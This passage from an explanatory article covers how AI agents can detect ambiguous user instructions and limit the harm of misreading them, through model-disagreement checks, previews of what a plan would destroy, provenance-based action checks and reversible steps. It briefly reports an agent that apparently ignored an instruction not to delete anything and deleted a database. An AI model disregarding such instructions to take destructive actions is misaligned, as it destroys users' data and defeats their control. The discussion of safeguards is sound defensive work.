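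The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the students as on texts the students labeled unanimously. In the seven studies where the students agreed with each other most, the models' average disagreement was 0.250 on the divided texts and 0.075 on the unanimous ones. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.239 and 0.085. For scale, a split of 11 models to 2 gives about 0.26.

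Nakamura and colleagues propose sending people the texts on which models disagree. An agent can do much the same by asking the user when two models' lists lead to different results. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of labeling rules more clearly, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students.

The tutoring study doesn't contradict this. In both studies, capable models agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with each other. Models can disagree more on unclear cases and still share a tendency to agree on some cases where they should not. Nakamura and colleagues call disagreement an imperfect proxy for ambiguity, and they also have people check a random sample of texts, including some on which the models agreed.

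### Estimating what both models missed

Two blind lists also make it possible to estimate how many readings are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch one day and check what share of the next day's catch is marked.

Suppose the first model lists 12 readings, the second lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second model found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all readings, its 10 are two thirds of the total:

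$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15.$$

The two lists together contain $12 + 10 - 8 = 14$ different readings, so about one is still missing.

Estimating the total number of readings from the overlap between two models' lists works only if the second model is as likely to find a reading the first one missed as a reading the first one found. When the models tend to miss the same readings, the second is more likely to find those the first one found. The overlap is then too large, and the estimated total is too small.

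The error can be serious. Suppose the two models that each miss 20% of readings, with a correlation of 0.3, check many instructions that have 100 valid readings in total. On average, each model lists 80 and both miss 8.8, so the lists share 68.8. The estimated total is $80 \times 80 / 68.8$, or about 93. The two lists contain 91.2 different readings, so a developer would conclude that about two are missing, when the real number is almost nine.

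Like the Good–Turing estimate, this estimate excludes readings that the models would never produce. If all 14 readings in the smaller example involve deleting contacts, the estimate of 15 covers only deletion readings.

Gorbett and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose two models are asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, each has made a mistake, which we can see without knowing the right answer. But if both say only that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent and look like agreement on the truth. No number of unlabeled answers can distinguish this shared mistake from agreement on the right answer. Two lists that contain only deletions are consistent in the same way.

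A large estimate of missing readings is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a small one is only weak evidence that few are missing. The agent also has to keep each list hidden from the model writing the other. A critic's additions can't be used for the estimate, because the critic deliberately avoids repeating the first list and the overlap would be close to zero. If the agent matches readings by wording instead of by result, it will miss some matches, making the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

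### Which design and which model to choose

For finding readings, the evidence favors having the second model write its list without seeing the first. The second model then can't copy the first one's mistakes, any difference between the lists is a useful sign of ambiguity, and only lists written this way can be used to estimate what is missing. This evidence is partly indirect because none of these studies compared the three designs on the same instructions.

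Xu and colleagues provide one hint that a second model notices things the first one missed. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol explain, from the same evidence, why models had failed certain benchmark questions. Opus's explanations cited an open choice in the wording for 16 questions, and GPT-6 Sol's did so for 35. GPT-6 Sol may have applied the label more loosely, but an agent that merged their findings would have had more choices to examine.

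A critic is still worth adding after the lists are merged, since it can identify an assumption that all the readings share. Like the infilling model, it should only add readings. A plan-only check belongs just before the agent acts and works best on the exact script.

A second list is easy to justify when a mistake would be serious. In the earlier calculation, another round of searching was worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 60 chance of finding the intended reading. If the first model misses that reading 20% of the time and both models miss it 8.8% of the time, the second model finds what the first missed in 11.2% of cases, or about one in nine.

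The second model's skill at finding readings matters more than whether it comes from a different family. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern when they used other models to detect the repeated errors of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their detection score was 0.825 without a second model. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.836 if the model was from the same family and 0.845 if it was from a different one. With models of about 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.869 for the same family and 0.879 for a different one.

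Since pairs of models differ so much, developers should test the pair they plan to use on requests whose meanings users have confirmed, and count the readings that both models miss. With 200 confirmed readings, a measured joint miss rate of 8.8% would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

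## What protects the user when nobody has thought of the reading?

Even if an agent merges two models' lists of readings, some readings will be missing from both. The agent can still word its question to allow an unexpected answer, show the user what its plan would destroy, and arrange the work so that mistakes can be undone. None of these safeguards requires anyone to think of the missing reading, but each lets some mistakes through.

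### An entry for "some other reading"

The simplest safeguard is to add "the user means something else" to the list. In the contacts example, this entry covers merging the duplicates, archiving them and any other reading the agent hasn't thought of.

The agent can't compare the "something else" entry with the others, because it doesn't describe an action and so has no result to work out. If the agent assumes that the unknown result differs from the rest, it will ask about every instruction, and if it assumes that the result is the same, the entry has no effect. The agent can only give the entry a weight and, when that weight is high enough, ask an open question or halt. The "everything else" label of Noorani and colleagues works in much the same way.

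An early version comes from robotics. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask a person what to do next:

1. A language model writes four different next steps. For "place the bowl in the microwave", two of them might be to use the plastic bowl or the metal one.
2. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
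3. The model gives each option a probability.
4. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 scenarios with known right answers, removes the options that fall below a threshold.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person. That person can choose an option, describe the right action if it isn't listed, or halt the robot if the right option has been removed.

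With a target of 85%, a kitchen robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose an acceptable plan in 62%. GPT-3.5 tended to favor options D and E over A and B, and KnowNo compensated by asking for help in 86% of cases. So the weight a model gives to "an option not listed here" can depend partly on the letter next to it.

The robot asks only when more than one option survives. If the model gives "delete by email" a probability of 97% and "not listed" 1%, the agent will probably delete the contacts without asking. If only "not listed" survives, the agent should also ask, because it has no action to carry out. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always helps correctly, and a user who answers "email" while wanting a merge unknowingly breaks that assumption.

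Methods like KnowNo did badly on harder tasks. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one. In 42% of the pairs, only the user can settle the ambiguity, for instance by saying whether honey should go into the glass or the plastic container, so the robot should ask. In the rest, common sense or kitchen safety settles the matter, and the robot should usually not ask.

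Whether the robot asked had almost nothing to do with whether it needed to. KnowNo never asked with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With Llama-3-8B, it asked in 50% of the tasks where it should have and in 52% of the others, including the clear ones. A related method, LofreeCP, asked in at least 99% of all tasks with Llama-2-7B.

The difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of this. Ivanova and colleagues got a 79% success rate with the same method on KnowNo's own tasks, which have three or four objects in a scene, while AmbiK's scenes average about 23. But the prompts Ivanova and colleagues used offer the model only options A to D. They seem to have left out "an option not listed here", so the results don't show whether it would have helped. All four models are also far behind those of late 2026.

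### When the user's answer is not on the menu

An agent that offers "by name", "by email" and "none of these" relies on users to notice when their answer is missing. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because a survey can ask open questions, which people answer in their own words, or closed questions, which people answer by choosing from a list.

Pew Research Center's *Pew Question And Survey Design Article 1 New York School Resources* (2025) describes an experiment from after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who chose from a list, 58% picked the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Voters given the list could also give an answer that wasn't on it, but only 8% did.

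Some people who would have named another issue evidently chose the economy once they saw it on the list. The list may have reminded them of something they cared about, or they may have settled for an answer that was close enough. A reminder can help in a clarifying question, since a user may not have thought about how to match duplicates. But a user who settles for a listed reading gets a result they didn't want.

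*What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?* (Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel, 2020) describes the classic experiments by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) and by Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987). The researchers gave open and closed versions of the same question to different groups. They asked about the most important problem facing the United States, what people most wanted in a job, and the most important world events since 1930. The two versions sometimes gave different results, but both produced reasonable data. A menu of closed answers is therefore not misleading in itself. It probably does most harm when it omits an answer that many people would have given, and an agent can't tell from its own list whether that has happened.

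Open questions have limits too. In a passage that Effortmark's *Book review* quotes, Schuman and Presser warn that the wording of an open question can restrict the answers in ways its author didn't intend. Asked the open question "How should I find the duplicates?", a user who wants a merge would still answer "by email". "What should your address book look like when I'm done?" allows the answer "the same people, with all my notes". People also skip open questions more often. In the German election surveys that Silber and colleagues analyzed, 4–8% of the non-voters didn't answer an open question about their reasons for not voting, while fewer than 2% of people skipped the closed questions.

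A "none of these" button helps some users, but a developer can't use it to measure how often readings are missing. Schuman (2012) points out in *Comment on David Moore’s “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us”* that the share of people who answer "don't know" depends on how far the question encourages or discourages that answer. The same is probably true of "none of these". Suppose 20% of users want something that isn't on the menu, and three quarters of them settle for a listed option. Only 5% of users press the button, so the developer underestimates the problem by a factor of four. About 16% of the users who choose a listed option (15 in 95) get the wrong result.

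Schuman and Presser recommended comparing open and closed versions whenever a researcher develops a new question. A developer could do the same by showing some users the menu and asking others an open question about the result they want, then counting how many of the open answers don't fit the menu.

Better menus would still not have saved the notes in the contacts example, because the user's answer, "email", was already on the list.

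### Showing what the plan would destroy

The agent could instead have shown the user a preview before it changed anything: "70 entries will be deleted, 25 with notes found nowhere else." A user who wants to keep those notes can object at once, without working out that the agent took "remove" to mean "delete". This works even if the agent never thought of a merge.

A useful preview takes three steps:

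1. The agent runs the exact script it plans to use on a copy of the address book.
2. A program compares the copy with the original and lists every piece of information that the original has and the copy lacks.
3. The agent shows the user these losses, with a few examples, and waits for approval.

Let $B$ be the set of facts in the address book before the change and $A$ the set afterwards. The preview shows $B \setminus A$, the facts the change would remove. The agent can compute this without listing any readings.

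The result depends on what the program treats as a fact. A count of entries can't distinguish a deletion from a merge, and a comparison of whole entries shows only the 70 deletions that the user expects. Only a field-by-field comparison shows the 25 notes. The developer must choose in advance what to compare, so a preview can rest on a mistaken assumption, just as a list of readings can. Comparing every field is a sensible default because it requires the fewest guesses about what the user values.

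A preview of losses also misses harm where nothing is lost. If the agent merges entries for two different people named Maria Garcia, every phone number and note survives, but the user can no longer tell whose is whose. A preview should show what the agent will combine or change as well as what it will delete. Even then, it gives the user little help in spotting work the agent has left undone. If the user also wanted to remove duplicates with the same phone number, the preview wouldn't show them.

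A test on a copy can miss effects on other systems. If the address book syncs with a directory that 30 colleagues share, the test won't show that they will lose the entries too. The agent has to look up which other systems the real address book is connected to and include them in the preview.

Users often need only a few totals to check a big job, if the program groups the effects well. They don't have to read a list of 50,000 files, which nobody would do. Before the September deletion described earlier, a preview could have reported that the script would delete 55,550 files, 48,218 of them outside the old mirror, provided the program followed the links as the script did. But a summary can also hide the problem. "Minor differences in 25 entries" would accurately describe the lost notes, and the user would probably approve it. The program should put irreplaceable information first and let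 the user decide what is minor.

### Tracing each action back to the request

A preview relies on the user to spot the problem. An automatic check can instead look for evidence that the user asked for what the agent is about to do. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, base such a check on *provenance analysis*, the study of where something came from and how it was made. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, stops the agent before any action that would change something and goes through three stages:

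1. *The tool.* A model judges whether the tool fits the step the agent says it is working on. An agent that should request \$30 from Daniel fails if it chooses the tool for sending money.
2. *The details.* The model looks for the source of each value in the user's request or in earlier results. An amount of \$300 fails if the user wrote \$30, but \$1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at \$850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
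3. *The interpretation.* The model looks for other actions that the request and the earlier results would support equally well. If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so the system blocks the action and the agent can ask.

In the third stage, the model doesn't see the agent's proposed action. This is meant to keep the model from simply justifying the agent's choice.

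ProvenanceGuard was tested with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. Most of the faulty runs in Agent-SafetyBench involved requests with missing information, while WorkBench had a broader mix of mistakes. For comparison, the same models also judged each action from a single prompt, with and without the provenance criteria. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

| | Simple prompt | Prompt with provenance criteria | ProvenanceGuard |
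|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs let through, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs let through, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Acceptable runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

On Agent-SafetyBench, much of the improvement came from the criteria alone, and the separate stages removed most of the remaining errors. On WorkBench, the stages mainly reduced interruptions. With two of the stronger models, GPT-5 (7% against 2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (20% against 13%), ProvenanceGuard let through more faulty WorkBench runs than the simple prompt did. The check cost about one cent per case on average for the four commercial models whose costs the researchers measured.

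These are good results for requests like "handle it", which obviously lack information. "Remove the duplicate contacts" would be a harder test. Deleting fits the step "delete one entry from each pair", so it passes the first stage. The 70 entries come from the agent's own search and the user's answer "email", so it passes the second. In the third stage, the model has to list merging as an alternative, which the agent failed to do. This stage is another divergence check, with a list of actions instead of readings.

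The design makes merging even harder to find, because a rival action counts only if it serves the same step of the agent's plan. If that step is "delete one entry from each pair", merging doesn't serve it. She and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's plan can justify an action even when the plan goes against what the user wanted. They considered having the system work out its own plan from the request, but this would take longer and the second plan could be wrong too. Neither benchmark in their tests recorded the agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them afterwards, which may also have affected the results.

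A developer could apply the same idea to the losses shown in a preview instead of to the action. The agent would have to find the part of the request that supports losing 25 notes. The user asked it to remove duplicates, but a note that exists in only one place has no duplicate. This would expose the problem without anyone naming the merge reading. She and colleagues did not test this version, and a model might still reason that deleting an entry naturally includes deleting its notes.

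### Making mistakes cheap to undo

If every check passes and the agent still acts on the wrong reading, the user's loss depends on whether they can undo the action. One group of researchers notes that restricting what an agent can do limits the harm but doesn't show whether an action is what the user intended. Such restrictions are therefore useful here, since they work the same way whether or not anyone listed the reading.

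In the earlier calculation, a correct clean-up was worth 1, a wrong deletion $-5$ and a question $-0.1$. Suppose the agent moves the 70 entries to a "removed duplicates" folder instead of deleting them. If the user can restore them in a few minutes, a mistake might be worth only $-0.5$. The agent still won't ask whether the user wanted the entries merged, because it hasn't listed that reading, but its mistake now does a tenth as much harm.

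The user has to notice the mistake before the folder is emptied. If only half of the users do, the average value of a mistake is

$$0.5 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2.75.$$

The difference also affects when the agent should ask. By the same reasoning as before, if a mistake is worth $-L$ and the agent gives the merge reading a weight of $p$, it should ask when

$$p > \frac{0.1}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 0.5$ the threshold is 6.7%, and with $L = 2.75$ it is 2.7%. An agent that assumes users will catch every mistake in time will therefore ask too rarely. A folder that empties after 30 days offers less protection than it seems to, because a user may not look for an old note for months.

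The form of the backup matters too. If the agent saves the whole address book, a user who restores it in March loses every contact added since January. A separate file with the 70 removed entries lets the user recover the notes and keep everything else.

Keeping a copy can itself go against the user's wishes. Someone who removes contacts for privacy may want them gone for good, and an agent that quietly archives them has acted on a different reading. The agent can deal with this by telling the user that a copy exists, where it is and when it will be deleted.

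It is safer still to work on a copy of the data and replace the original only after the user approves the result, provided the copy is really separate. The old mirror in the September incident wasn't, because it contained links into the live project. An agent can search for such links, or change something harmless in the copy and confirm that the original stays the same, but one such test covers only one possible connection. It is more reliable to run the agent's script under an account that can't write to the original, because the operating system will then refuse the change even if the script follows a link that nobody knew about.

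Narrow permissions have the same advantage over written rules. An agent can disregard an instruction not to delete anything, as the one at PocketOS apparently did, but it can't delete a database if its login doesn't allow deletion. A developer could let a contacts agent edit and move entries but not erase them, or require approval after ten deletions. An agent with permission to edit entries could still blank out every note without deleting any contacts. Permissions that are too narrow also prevent an agent from doing its job.

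### Approvals that nobody reads

Most of these safeguards end with a person approving something. People who see too many approval requests may start approving them without reading, much as participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment spent less time reviewing a recommendation after they had answered questions about it. Even a fairly accurate check can produce too many requests when mistakes are rare. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs are faulty, and ProvenanceGuard performs as it did on WorkBench, stopping 81.3% of faulty runs and 13% of successful ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it stops about 16 faulty ones and 127 successful ones, so only about one interruption in nine prevents a mistake. Some of the successful runs may have started from an unclear request, though, in which case a question was reasonable.

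Reversible steps are a good answer to this objection because the agent doesn't need approval for a change the user can easily undo. It can move 70 entries to a folder without asking, report what it did, and request approval only before erasing them. The user then sees one request per job instead of one per step, and that request concerns the step where a mistake would be permanent.

Backups can't undo actions that take effect outside the user's own systems. Once an agent has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, the disclosure can't be reversed. A payment may be recoverable, but only if someone else cooperates. The agent can prepare a draft, show the exact recipients and attachments, and hold the message for ten minutes before sending it. The delay helps users who realize their mistake quickly, but a user who sees nothing wrong with the draft will let it go out.
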